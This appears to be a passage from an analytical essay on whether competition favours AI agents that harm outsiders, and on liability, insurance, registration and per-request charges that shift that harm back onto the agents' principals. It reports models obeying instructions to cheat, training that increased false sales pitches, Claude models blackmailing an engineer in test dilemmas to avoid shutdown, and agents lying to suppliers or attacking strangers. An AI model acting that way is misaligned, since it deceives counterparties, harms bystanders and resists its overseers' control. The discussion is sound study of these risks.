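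The database operator's main weakness is in tracing excess load to its source. If it could trace all the excess load it noticed, the returned share would rise to 22.5%, just short of what restraint requires, and a slightly firmer response would make up the difference. Wikimedia's call for AI companies to make their systems easy to identify is therefore valuable, though the operator would still have to limit or charge the heavy users once it knew who they were.

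The low figures for the tennis courts describe what other players can do. A player who finds the booking page full doesn't know that one person holds five slots. But the city has records of every late cancellation and the account behind it. If it acted on a third of them and recovered the full loss each time, hoarding would no longer be worthwhile. The gym in Melbourne probably had similar records, though it would have had to think to check them for members whom another member's agent had removed.

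The wiki is the hardest case. Even if the moderator could trace every junk page, the principal would bear only 5% of the harm, half the share needed for restraint. A volunteer who has just spent 40 hours deleting pages may also not want to spend another 40 trying to recover $1,000 from a company in another country.

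## What competition selects for once external harm is counted

In most of the worked examples so far, aggression leaves the principal somewhat better off than restraint would. If principals notice which agents do better and choose them more often, aggressive agents will become more common. Several researchers have compared this process to natural selection or modeled it as a market. They disagree about where it leads, partly because they make different assumptions about who bears the harm.

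### Theories of selection among AI agents

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favor selfish AI. By "selfish" he means behavior that helps an agent spread at other people's expense, whether or not the agent intends it. The biologist Richard Lewontin showed that natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, some spread more than others, and new individuals resemble the ones they came from. AI agents meet all three: companies offer many kinds, buyers adopt some more than others, and developers base new versions on successful old ones.

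On this view, competition favors selfish agents because they have more options. An agent ordered not to get caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also break the law when it can avoid detection. The argument assumes that someone other than the agent's owner bears most of the harm. If the owner had to pay for all of it, breaking the law would be worthwhile only when the gain exceeded the harm.

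The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the same conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people kill dogs that attack humans or stop them from breeding. AI development so far resembles domestication, since people decide which systems to build, copy and sell, and can weed out those that deceive their users. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which copied themselves and competed without human control would be dangerous.

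A breeder's control protects other people only if the breeder wants to protect them. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this with the example of a military that selects its most lethal AI systems. Those systems would be domesticated, because people would choose which ones to copy, but they would not be safe. Similarly, a retailer that deliberately picks the most profitable agent may still end up with one that overloads the websites of 300 small shops.

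Their main evidence that competition can make a technology safer comes from aviation. Airlines compete on safety because passengers care about it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the airline paid costly legal settlements, which contributed to its bankruptcy. But a crash harms the airline's own customers first, so aviation is a good comparison for an agent that deletes its principal's database and a poor one for an agent that fills a stranger's wiki with junk.

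Nuclear power is a closer match, because a reactor accident can harm people who never bought its electricity. It too has become much safer, but under regulation that some analysts consider excessive. Boudry and Friederich likewise conclude that competition need not erode the safety of AI, provided that customers, regulators and liability law reward safe products.

Breeders also have to see what they are selecting. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which breeders cannot see this perfectly. Machines in this economy make both consumer goods and new machines, and each machine's software divides its output between the two. New machines run the same software as the machine that made them, so software that makes too many of them spreads faster but leaves people with less to consume.

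If buyers know exactly what each machine's software does, they pay less for machines that overproduce copies, so firms use fewer of those machines and they die out. If buyers have to rely on even slightly unreliable signs of performance, that protection fails. The only stable outcome is then one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

This happens because buyers can hardly detect a very small deviation. Suppose that software which diverts an extra fraction *d* of output to new machines gains *d* in how fast it spreads, and loses 100*d*² because buyers pay less for it. Software that diverts an extra 10% gains 0.1 and loses 1, so it dies out. Software that diverts an extra 0.1% gains 0.001 and loses only 0.0001, so it spreads, and a version that diverts slightly more can then replace it.

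In this model consumers bear the harm, and only the price of a machine can shift any of it back to the firms involved. The extreme result depends on machines that build more machines like themselves, which booking and purchasing agents do not do. The point about small deviations applies more widely. For example, a supplier may well catch an agent that claims a rival offered half the usual price, but miss one that understates a rival's real quote by 2%.

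Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, treat choosing an agent as a game, in which each person's best choice can depend on what the others choose, rather than as an evolutionary process. In their example, two parties bargaining over a contract can each use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. The second party can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices and improves its bargaining position. Whatever the other side does, the first party does better with the cheap model, and the second does better with the cheap model and the tool. Both then receive a payoff of 3.90. With strong models and no tool, the first would have received 3.91 and the second 4.23.

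These payoffs cover only the two bargainers, so the people choosing the agents bear all the harm they count. Outsiders could gain or lose from the same choices. When two vending machine owners have agents that keep undercutting each other's prices, both owners might wish they had chosen differently, but their customers get cheaper drinks. An arrangement that made both owners better off could be a cartel. Showing that competition hurts the competitors therefore does not show that it hurts everyone.

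### How quickly a small advantage adds up

None of these theories predicts how fast aggressive agents would spread, but a simple growth model gives some idea. Suppose that 10% of the agents in use are aggressive, so there is one aggressive agent for every nine restrained ones, or odds of 1 to 9. Each quarter, some principals replace their agents and favor the kind that has been doing better. If this multiplies the odds by 1 + *s* each quarter, then after *n* quarters

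odds = (1/9) × (1 + *s*)ⁿ.

With *s* at 5%, the odds after ten years (40 quarters) are about 0.78 to 1, so 44% of agents are aggressive.

| Change in odds each quarter | Aggressive share after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| +10% | 43% | 83% |
| +5% | 23% | 44% |
| +1% | 12% | 14% |
| −5% | 4% | 1.4% |

A 5% advantage would be hard for any one principal to notice in a single quarter, but over a decade it more than quadruples the share of agents that are aggressive. A 5% disadvantage nearly eliminates them over the same period.

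The sign of *s* depends on whether aggression pays. In the example of the retailer whose agent checks prices every few seconds, aggression left the retailer $270 a month ahead when 300 small shops each bore a little of the cost, and $564 behind when one hosting platform bore it all. Suppose that every $54 of monthly advantage raises the odds that an agent is aggressive by 1% a quarter. The share of aggressive agents would then rise from 10% to 44% among retailers that watch small independent shops, and fall to about 0.1% among those that watch shops on the platform, even though the agents do the same thing in both markets.

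Competition can favor restraint in one kind of conduct and aggression in another, even within the same agent. It may make agents that delete their principals' files less common and agents that invent quotes more common.

Selection also depends on how well principals do relative to each other, not on whether they do well overall. In the example of 100 principals sharing a free database, 44 aggressive agents would cost every principal $88 a month. The principals of those agents would each gain $50 from the extra queries, leaving them $38 worse off, while the other 56 would be $88 worse off. Anyone comparing the two groups would conclude that aggressive agents do better, and their share would keep growing even though everyone would have been better off without them.

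However, a constant advantage is a strong assumption. Inventing quotes should work less well as more agents do it, because suppliers will stop matching quotes they cannot check. If the advantage vanished once 30% of buyers' agents lied, the share that lie would level off at 30%. Developers also replace their models every few months, so an advantage may not last ten years. A provider that sets the same limits for all its customers can also take an aggressive option off the market.

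### What people choose when somebody else pays

The growth model assumes that principals choose whatever is profitable. But many people would rather not cheat even if nobody would find out, and if enough principals feel this way, *s* could be negative where profit alone would make it positive. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens to this reluctance when people can delegate the task to a machine.

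In the first of their 13 experiments, 597 people had to report ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest person could expect about 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes would get 60. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others gave a machine instructions for reporting them.

| How people took part | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
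| Told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were nearly the same among the half who did. Köbis and colleagues think that people feel less dishonest when they can get a machine to cheat without telling it how. Someone who has to write "if the die shows 1, report 6" cannot avoid seeing that as a lie, but turning a dial towards profit is easier to excuse.

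The dial resembles how principals instruct agents, since they usually set a goal and leave the method open. But the stakes were tiny, and some people may have seen an intermediate setting as a reasonable compromise. When participants instead wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for any cheating, and they were no more likely to ask it of a machine than of a person. Principals also instruct today's agents in ordinary language, but they often write something like "get the best price", which is closer to the dial than to a rule for every roll.

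Machine agents followed instructions to cheat more often than human agents did. Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. In the die task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each followed 98% of such instructions, and Llama 3.3 followed 79%. Delegating to a machine therefore removes a check on cheating that a reluctant employee would have provided.

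All four models are now very old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The researchers also found that adding a warning reduced cheating. An outright ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the principal's instructions, worked best. A general reminder about fairness was less effective, though it would be much easier to use across many tasks.

Cheating in the die task took money from the researchers, but in a later experiment it took money from a charity. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, knowing that 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross as a tax. Those who instructed a person to declare it for them wanted to declare 85.0% of their income on average, and those who instructed a machine wanted to declare 82.9%. If the agents followed their instructions, the charity would have received $29.75 for every $100 earned by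 the first group and $29.02 for every $100 earned by the second.

The participants bore none of the charity's loss, so anyone who cared only about money would have declared nothing. Most of the income was still going to be declared, which suggests that conscience can protect outsiders when neither the law nor the market does. But the participants were individuals with little at stake and no competitors. A company that gives up money to avoid harming outsiders may lose customers to one that does not.

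Real buyers often choose a product by its record instead of writing instructions for it. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed principals how various agents had reported past die rolls and let them pick one. The principals preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

This is direct evidence that some people want a badly behaved agent. However, dishonesty here earned the principal money and carried no risk, so the situation is more like the case of the invented quote than that of the deleted database. A more informative experiment would let the dishonest agents occasionally steal from their own principals and measure how much theft it takes before people switch to honest agents.

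### What training for success rewards

Principals may also get an aggressive agent without choosing one, if developers train it on whichever outputs win. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two competing messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini said which they preferred and why.

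El and Zou then trained each model on the messages most of the audience had preferred. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They compared each trained model with its untrained original on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and had GPT-4o check the messages for false or harmful content. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

The results below are for the version that used the audience's comments. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of its contests against the original.

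| Task and model | Gain in win rate | False content before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False content increased in five of the six cases. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Nobody asked for these changes. Darwin distinguished breeders who aim for a trait from those who produce one unintentionally by keeping the animals they like best. A developer who keeps the pitches that sell best is like the second kind of breeder, and may not know that some of the pitches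 are false.

The increase in deception is smaller than the paper's abstract makes it look. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different versions of the training. The version that gained 6.3 points in sales raised deception by 5.7%. The 14% rise amounts to about three more false pitches in every thousand, and even that is uncertain, because GPT-4o checked the pitches three times and in two of those rounds flagged the same proportion before and after training.

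Most of the trained model's gain must have come from pitches that the checker considered honest. False pitches made up 2.6% of its pitches. Even if they had won every contest, they would have added only 1.3 points to the win rate, out of a total gain of 5.9. On social media, Llama became more popular while its posts became more accurate. In these experiments, competition mainly rewarded better writing, and the falsehoods were usually a side effect.

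Some of the increases are better supported. Qwen's false social media posts nearly tripled, and the three rounds of checking closely agreed. When El and Zou repeated the experiments with a different simulated audience, false sales claims and populist campaign language again became more common on average, but election disinformation did not. Human readers preferred Llama's sales pitches from after training to those from before it in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

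The design also leaves out most of what might deter lying. The simulated shoppers never received the watch case, so they could not discover that it was not silicone, return it or warn anyone else. The share of harm that came back to the seller was therefore effectively zero. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize made-up information and suggest testing this. Their experiments therefore show what competition rewards when customers judge only the message, which fits a campaign statement or a one-off sale better than a shop with regular customers.

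In Andon Labs' vending machine tests, where suppliers and customers could react to bad treatment, misconduct was not consistently linked to profit, partly because differences in skill affected profit so much. That could change once the leading agents are about equally skilled, because inventing a quote would then be one of the few ways left to gain an advantage.

### Whether care for the principal extends to outsiders

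The market argument can still hold if an agent's care is a single trait, because buyers who avoid careless agents for their own sake would then also protect outsiders. If care for the principal and care for outsiders are separate traits, buyers will reward only the first, and they would get agents that are careful with their principals' property but ruthless with other people's.

If agents that harm outsiders are also more likely to harm their own principals, that extra loss counts against aggression when testing whether it pays. Suppose an agent saves its principal $100 a month by inventing quotes, but $10 of the suppliers' loss comes back to the principal. The principal also has a database that would cost $20,000 to replace. If lying to suppliers is unrelated to destroying databases, the principal gains $90 a month from the lying agent. If lying agents are also more likely to destroy the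 database, by more than 0.45 percentage points a month, the expected extra loss exceeds $90 and the principal does better with an honest agent.

If a backup reduced the cost of losing the database to $2,000, the principal would have a reason to switch agents only if the liar were at least 4.5 percentage points more likely to destroy it each month. Principals who protect themselves with backups and restricted permissions therefore have less reason to drop an agent that harms strangers, even if agents that are careless with strangers are also careless with their principals.

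Research on emergent misalignment offers some support for the idea that a single trait leads agents to harm both outsiders and their own principals. As El and Zou summarize the work of Jan Betley and colleagues, models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples begin to behave harmfully or deceptively in unrelated areas too. A provider that trained an agent to cheat suppliers might therefore end up with one that also cheats its owner, which would give customers a selfish reason to object. But El and Zou also cite research by Kaczér and colleagues on a defense that reduces this spread but somewhat lowers the model's performance. If such defenses come to lower performance less, providers may be able to limit the bad behavior to situations where it is profitable.

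Good behavior may spread less easily than bad. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well only reduced misbehavior from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this training, it fell to about 1%.

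A very low rate of misbehavior on these dilemmas did not guarantee good behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Another method did carry over. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which the model gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. Although the model faced no dilemma itself, its misbehavior fell to about 1%. This took about one twenty-eighth as much training data as the similar dilemmas had needed. The model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests.

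Whether customers' complaints also protect strangers could therefore depend heavily on how providers respond. Suppose customers complain that an agent deletes their files. If the provider trains it on examples of leaving the customer's files alone, it may learn only that, and still delete a stranger's booking. If the provider teaches it why people should not destroy what belongs to others, strangers may benefit too. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that the broader lesson can also be cheaper to teach, so even a provider that doesn't care about strangers might choose it.

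These experiments used models that are now old, and they do not compare how a model treats its principal with how it treats outsiders. In the blackmail test, for instance, the model threatens someone on its own side. Anthropic does not consider the wider problem solved. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company increasingly needs to study what happens inside its models, partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

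There is also evidence that an agent's care for its owner can be separate from its care for outsiders. In Andon Labs' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to fix prices but still lied to its suppliers. If one kind of good conduct towards outsiders is a poor guide to another, loyalty to an owner may be an even weaker guide to how an agent treats strangers. Boudry and Friederich mention fighting dogs that people have bred to be vicious towards anyone but their guardian, so breeders have separated loyalty from gentleness towards strangers in at least one species. They add that dangerous breeds sometimes attack their owners too, so the separation is imperfect.

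Buyers may struggle to tell whether an agent cares about other people or has only learned to leave its principal's property alone. Its record with the principal would look the same either way, and reading its written reasoning may become less helpful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes Ely and Szentes's assumption of imperfect knowledge realistic, although the self-copying machines in their model are not.

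An experiment could measure the carry-over. Researchers could give an agent tasks that it can finish faster by deleting a file, which belongs to the principal in half the runs and to a stranger in the rest. They would then train it only on examples of sparing the principal's files and see whether it deleted fewer of the strangers' files too. If it did, buyers' self-interest would protect at least some outsiders. The researchers should repeat the test after telling the agent that its principal will never be blamed for the strangers' losses, since many real principals are in that position.

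## Choosing a rule that charges the principal

Buyers who look after their own interests may never protect the strangers their agents harm. Lawmakers can make principals bear more of that harm in several ways. Registering agents makes harm easier to trace. Class actions and regulators can pursue losses that no single victim would sue over. Fixed damages raise the amount a victim can win, and compulsory insurance makes it more likely that there is money to pay it. A charge for each message or request applies even if no one complains.

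In the example of the retailer whose agent checks prices every few seconds, the 300 small shops lose $1,500 a month, and 2% of that loss falls back on the retailer. The retailer would save money by restraining the agent only if that share were above 20%. The table shows what each tool would achieve in this example if it worked perfectly and nothing else changed.

| Tool | What it improves | Returned share |
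|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% |
| Compulsory insurance or a bond | Recovery, where the retailer could not have paid | 4% |
| Registering agents and their principals | Tracing | 5% |
| Class action or public enforcement | Pursuit | 10% |
| Fixed award of ten times the loss | Recovery | 20% |
| Charge per request | Needs no claim | Up to 100% |

In this example the shops notice only half their loss, and most of these tools do nothing about the other half. Regulators could find some of that unnoticed loss by inspecting principals' records or testing agents.

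### Tracing agents and pursuing small losses

A register of agents could work like car number plates. A principal would register with a public body or a provider, and its agent would attach a signed identifier to every request. A shop with a rising hosting bill could find the identifier in its logs and ask the registrar whose it was. The registrar could keep the name private until somebody made a credible complaint, so that agents did not reveal their owners to every site they visited.

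The principals who cause the most harm have the least reason to register their agents. Websites could give them a reason by slowing down unregistered agents, but then the sites would be paying for their own protection, as they already do with filters and blocking.

Even a shopkeeper who knows whom to sue will not sue over $5, and a class action for all 300 shops would earn a lawyer only about $6,000. American law deals with a similar problem in telephone marketing by fixing the award in advance. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, someone who receives an illegal automated call or text can claim $500 without proving a loss, and up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. If each shop could claim $500 for the year, the lawyer's one-third share would be $50,000.

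The same $500 would strongly deter junk email. The company that gained $200 by sending 20,000 unwanted sales emails would lose money if one recipient won a claim. But if 100 recipients won, it would owe $50,000 for wasting $2,500 worth of people's time, and fear of such awards could also stop companies from sending emails that people would have wanted.

Regulators can act even if no one files a claim. If a regulator had a 5% chance each month of catching the retailer, a fine of more than $6,000 would, on average, outweigh the $300 that aggression earns it. The government would usually keep the fine, though, so the shops would still bear their losses.

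### The damages multiplier

When most victims never collect, courts can make up for it by awarding more to those who do. The standard formula divides the harm by the chance that the wrongdoer will have to pay. If the chance is 25%, the award should be four times the harm. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, finds an explicit version of the formula in Jeremy Bentham's work and credits its modern prominence to the economist Gary Becker.

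Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, treats offenses as external costs and assumes that people commit them when they expect to gain more than they could in other ways. Someone indifferent to risk will treat a 2% chance of losing $250 like a certain loss of $5. A government can therefore either catch many offenders and fine them a little or catch few and fine them a lot.

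Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, apply this to awards that exceed the victim's loss. They argue that courts should ordinarily make such awards if, and only if, the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American courts look instead at how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is.

With a returned share of 2%, courts would have to award 50 times the loss, or $250 for each $5, to make the retailer bear the full cost of its checking. This assumes that the shops still collect half of what courts award. A much smaller multiple could make restraint more profitable. At ten times the loss, the returned share is 20% and the retailer expects to pay $300, which exactly cancels its gain. More shopkeepers would probably claim $50 than would claim $5. If they pursued 25% of the harm they traced, up from 20%, the retailer would expect to pay $375,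 more than its gain.

The larger multiplier matters for principals who gain more. If a retailer made $1,000 a month from the same checking while the shops lost $1,500, it would continue if awards were multiplied by ten but stop if they were multiplied by fifty. A retailer that made $2,000 would continue under either rule, and an economist would want it to, because it gains more than the shops lose.

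Craswell warns that a single multiplier for everybody should usually be lower than this formula implies, because worse conduct is more likely to be punished. Suppose the retailer halved its checking. The harm would halve to $750, and because fewer shops would notice, the returned share would also halve, to 1%. The retailer's expected payments would fall by $22.50, from $30 to $7.50. A multiplier of about 33 would raise that saving to $750, the same as the harm avoided. A multiplier of 50 would raise it to $1,125, so the retailer might give up checks that were worth more than the harm they did.

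### Why large awards often fail

The US Supreme Court generally limits punitive damages, the part of an award beyond compensation, to less than ten times the compensation. Calandrillo (2010), in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, writes that this limit "makes zero sense" economically. A total award of ten times the loss is just within the limit, because the punitive part is nine times the loss. A fiftyfold award exceeds the limit, although the Court has left some room for higher ratios when the loss is small. In 2003 a federal appeals court upheld $186,000 in punitive damages for each of two guests bitten by bedbugs in a Chicago motel, about 37 times each guest's compensation.

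It is also unclear who should get the money. A shopkeeper who collects $250 for a $5 loss is being paid for harm to other shops. *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey, 2003) proposes openly treating such awards as compensation for the wider group. But in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case.

Multiplied awards do little to deter principals with few assets. In 2009 a California judge ordered Sanford Wallace, a prolific spammer, to pay Facebook $711 million, and Facebook said it did not expect to collect most of it. Craswell adds that the threat of a huge award may lead firms to operate with less capital, which would weaken deterrence further.

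Suppose a firm causes $5 million of harm, has a 25% chance of being punished, and can pay at most $10 million. Raising that chance to 50% has the same effect as keeping it at 25% and making the firm able to pay a $20 million award, because the expected payment is $5 million either way. Better tracing, which raises the chance of punishment, may deter firms more than this calculation suggests, since Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe the likelihood of punishment affects offenders more than its severity.

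Large awards can also stop useful activity. A court that believes the returned share is 2% will multiply the harm by 50. If the true share is 10%, the retailer will expect to pay $7,500 a month for $1,500 of harm. It may then give up checking that would have saved its customers $5,000. Large awards will lead lawyers on both sides to spend more on the case. In one of Craswell's examples, a defendant who caused $5 million of harm saves $5 million by persuading the court that the chance of punishment was 25% rather than 20%.

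### Insurance and bonds

Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of principals who cannot pay. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) recommend it for some uses of AI, together with strict liability for some harms. They compare the insurance to what drivers must carry, and argue that lower premiums for safer systems would reward care.

Whether insurance makes a principal more careful depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Take the programmer who owns $20,000 and whose agent could ruin $200,000 worth of other people's 3D printers. Under strict liability, an insurer would expect to pay $10,000 a year if nobody reviewed the agent's updates and $2,000 if somebody did. If the premium reflects this difference, the programmer saves $8,000 on the premium by spending $3,000 on the review. If every programmer pays the same premium, the review saves nothing.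 Insurance would then make the programmer less careful, because an uninsured programmer could lose $20,000.

A bond is money that a principal puts up in advance and forfeits if its agent does harm. The review would be worth its cost to the programmer only with at least $75,000 at stake, and a bond that large would shut out anyone who could not find a guarantor. Bonds work better for small harms, such as late cancellations, where a deposit of a few dollars is enough.

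### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary business policies at first did not mention AI, so they often paid for losses it caused, even though insurers had not meant to cover them. Lawyers call this "silent AI". In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. In January 2026 the organization that drafts standard wording for most American general liability policies introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Lyons (2026) writes in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers fear AI can turn an isolated error into thousands of identical claims at once.

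The broadest of these exclusions removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. In *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), a lawyer said that by August insurers were increasingly filing with state regulators to use the exclusions. If a principal has few assets, an exclusion can leave the victim uncompensated.

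Insurers that specialize in cyberattacks have mostly clarified their policies rather than excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The difficulty is that an agent can cause a loss using access its principal gave it, without any attacker or break-in. Some insurers may conclude that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event. They also have few past claims on which to base a price.

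New policies are filling some of the gap. In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell launched one for small American businesses that use agents. It covers the business's own losses and claims by other people, including when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). Cowbell considers how closely the business monitors its agents, how much they can do on their own, and what controls it has. A startup called Harbor plans to go further by monitoring all of a company's agents, blocking their bad decisions, and insuring the remaining risk (Insurance Business, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading*).

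Few businesses seem to have such cover yet. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, says in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026) that most have not bought AI-specific policies. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that many are relying on older policies that still have no wording on AI, which could lead to disputes over outsiders' claims.

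These policies cover harm to outsiders, but an insurer bases its premiums on the claims it expects to pay, which can be much smaller than the harm. If 300 shops lose $1,500 a month and recover $30, the retailer's insurer bases the premium on the $30. Cowbell illustrates its policy with duplicate payments to suppliers, an agent that runs up charges while sending customers wrong quotes, and a bookkeeping agent that files incorrect tax returns for clients. In each example, the loss falls on the business or someone it deals with, not on a bystander.

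Cowbell's questions about monitoring and control could still protect bystanders, because a business that supervises its agents to get a lower premium may also catch them harming strangers. No insurer appears to have published figures showing whether it charges more for agents that are careless only with outsiders. Cowbell's policy may also pay fines and punitive damages where the law allows. The insurer would then pay any multiplied award, which would deter the business only by raising its premiums.

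### Charging for each request

A charge avoids most of these difficulties because no one has to prove harm before it applies. Suppose the retailer's agent checks each of the 300 shops every five seconds, which makes about 156 million requests a month. At a thousandth of a cent per request, the retailer would pay about $1,555 a month, slightly more than the shops lose. A retailer whose agent checked each shop four times a day would pay 36 cents.

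Charges of this kind already exist. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, began letting some of them set a price for each page an AI crawler requests. An intermediary can add up millions of tiny charges and collect them together, which no shopkeeper could do.

An agent that passes for a human visitor avoids the charge. Email also has no single company that can collect the charge. The Storm network's 350 million pharmacy emails brought in less than $3,000, so even a thousandth of a cent per email would have made them unprofitable. But Storm sent them from hijacked computers, so the bill would have gone to the computers' owners.

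A charge also has to match the harm fairly closely. It works for server load because each request adds about the same load. But an honest email to a supplier and one with an invented quote use the same resources, so a charge based on resource use would discourage both equally.

### Liability, immunity and compensation funds

Governments also have to decide how to combine these tools. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares three approaches: liability, immunity for companies that accept audits, and funds that compensate victims regardless of fault.

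The case for liability is that it compensates victims and encourages whoever can prevent the harm to do so. Haykel thinks the developer is often the one who can, and suggests that a developer whose agent departed from accepted safety practice should have to prove it took reasonable precautions. The main objection is that victims will struggle to prove fault and causation. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a victim who was even 1% to blame may recover nothing, so a site whose weak security let an agent in could lose its claim.

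Under the second approach, companies give up secrecy in return for protection from lawsuits. A California bill from 2025, SB 813, would have let private bodies audit AI developers for serious risks. Developers that passed would have had a defense against claims for injury and property damage. Supporters hope audits will prevent harm. The main objection is that auditors who need developers as clients may compete by being lenient. Haykel adds that an audit can go out of date within weeks.

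Someone who loses a place in a queue has almost no legal claim, so they would lose little if developers became immune. They would benefit if developers received immunity in exchange for audits of how agents treat strangers, but SB 813's audits were to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and catastrophes. The RISE Act, a federal proposal, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products, provided the developers publish detailed documentation. The professionals, who are the principals, would remain responsible, so the bill would not reduce their share of the harm and might increase it.

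No-fault funds pay victims quickly and without a trial. New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries this way since 1974 and mostly bars them from suing. The main objection is that a shared fund weakens deterrence. If 1,000 retailers paid equally into a fund that covered the shops' $1,500 loss, the aggressive retailer's contribution would rise by $1.50 a month. The shops would get all their money back, but the returned share would fall from 2% to 0.1%.

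A fund could avoid this by charging more to principals with bad records, or by taking over the victims' claims. A fund that had paid 300 shops would hold 300 claims against the same retailer and could afford a lawyer. Its position would then be much like that of the single hosting platform that can recover most of its loss.

### Which tool suits which harm

For unsolicited messages, a small charge or refundable deposit is best wherever one company controls the channel. Fixed damages can help against businesses that send email under their own names. Bug reports are harder. If curl asked for a $20 deposit and returned it for every honest report, most careless senders would probably go away, but so might an amateur who had found a serious flaw. When an agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, he needed to know who was running the agent, and nobody could have set a sensible charge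 for the attack.

Deception calls for multiplied damages because the principal keeps nearly everything the counterparty loses. Under the earlier assumptions, the principal repays 10% of the loss from an invented quote, so payments would have to be ten times as large to remove the whole gain. Regulators could also pose as suppliers to test whether agents lie. American law already triples damages for price-fixing, and inspecting agents' emails would probably achieve more than raising damages again. None of these tools does much to help a desperate buyer who agrees to a very high price, because that bargain is usually lawful.

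When agents take **scarce capacity**, whoever runs the booking system or database can usually charge for it. The resident who books five tennis courts and cancels four gains $20 in convenience. A deposit of $6 a court, forfeited on late cancellation, would cost the resident $24, which is more than the convenience is worth. A deposit of $15 would match what the other players lose. Charges work less well when agents race for places in a popular class, because people with more money can afford to pay them. Drawing lots among everyone who applies within an hour would remove the advantage of speed, so nobody would need to buy an agent to keep up. Neither method would have stopped Andrew Bird's agent from removing a stranger from the gym's waitlist. The gym would have had to notice the removal and penalize Bird's account.

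For **damage to shared systems**, the best tool depends on the system. Compulsory insurance suits people who publish widely used software, because a bad update can destroy property and the owners have a good legal claim. A volunteer wiki needs money for the clean-up more than a lawsuit, so a fund paid for by the companies that supply agents would suit it better. The fund could pursue the principal if it could find one, and identifiers would help it do so. But none of these tools works well against an anonymous principal who runs an unregistered agent on a private machine and has too few assets to be worth suing.
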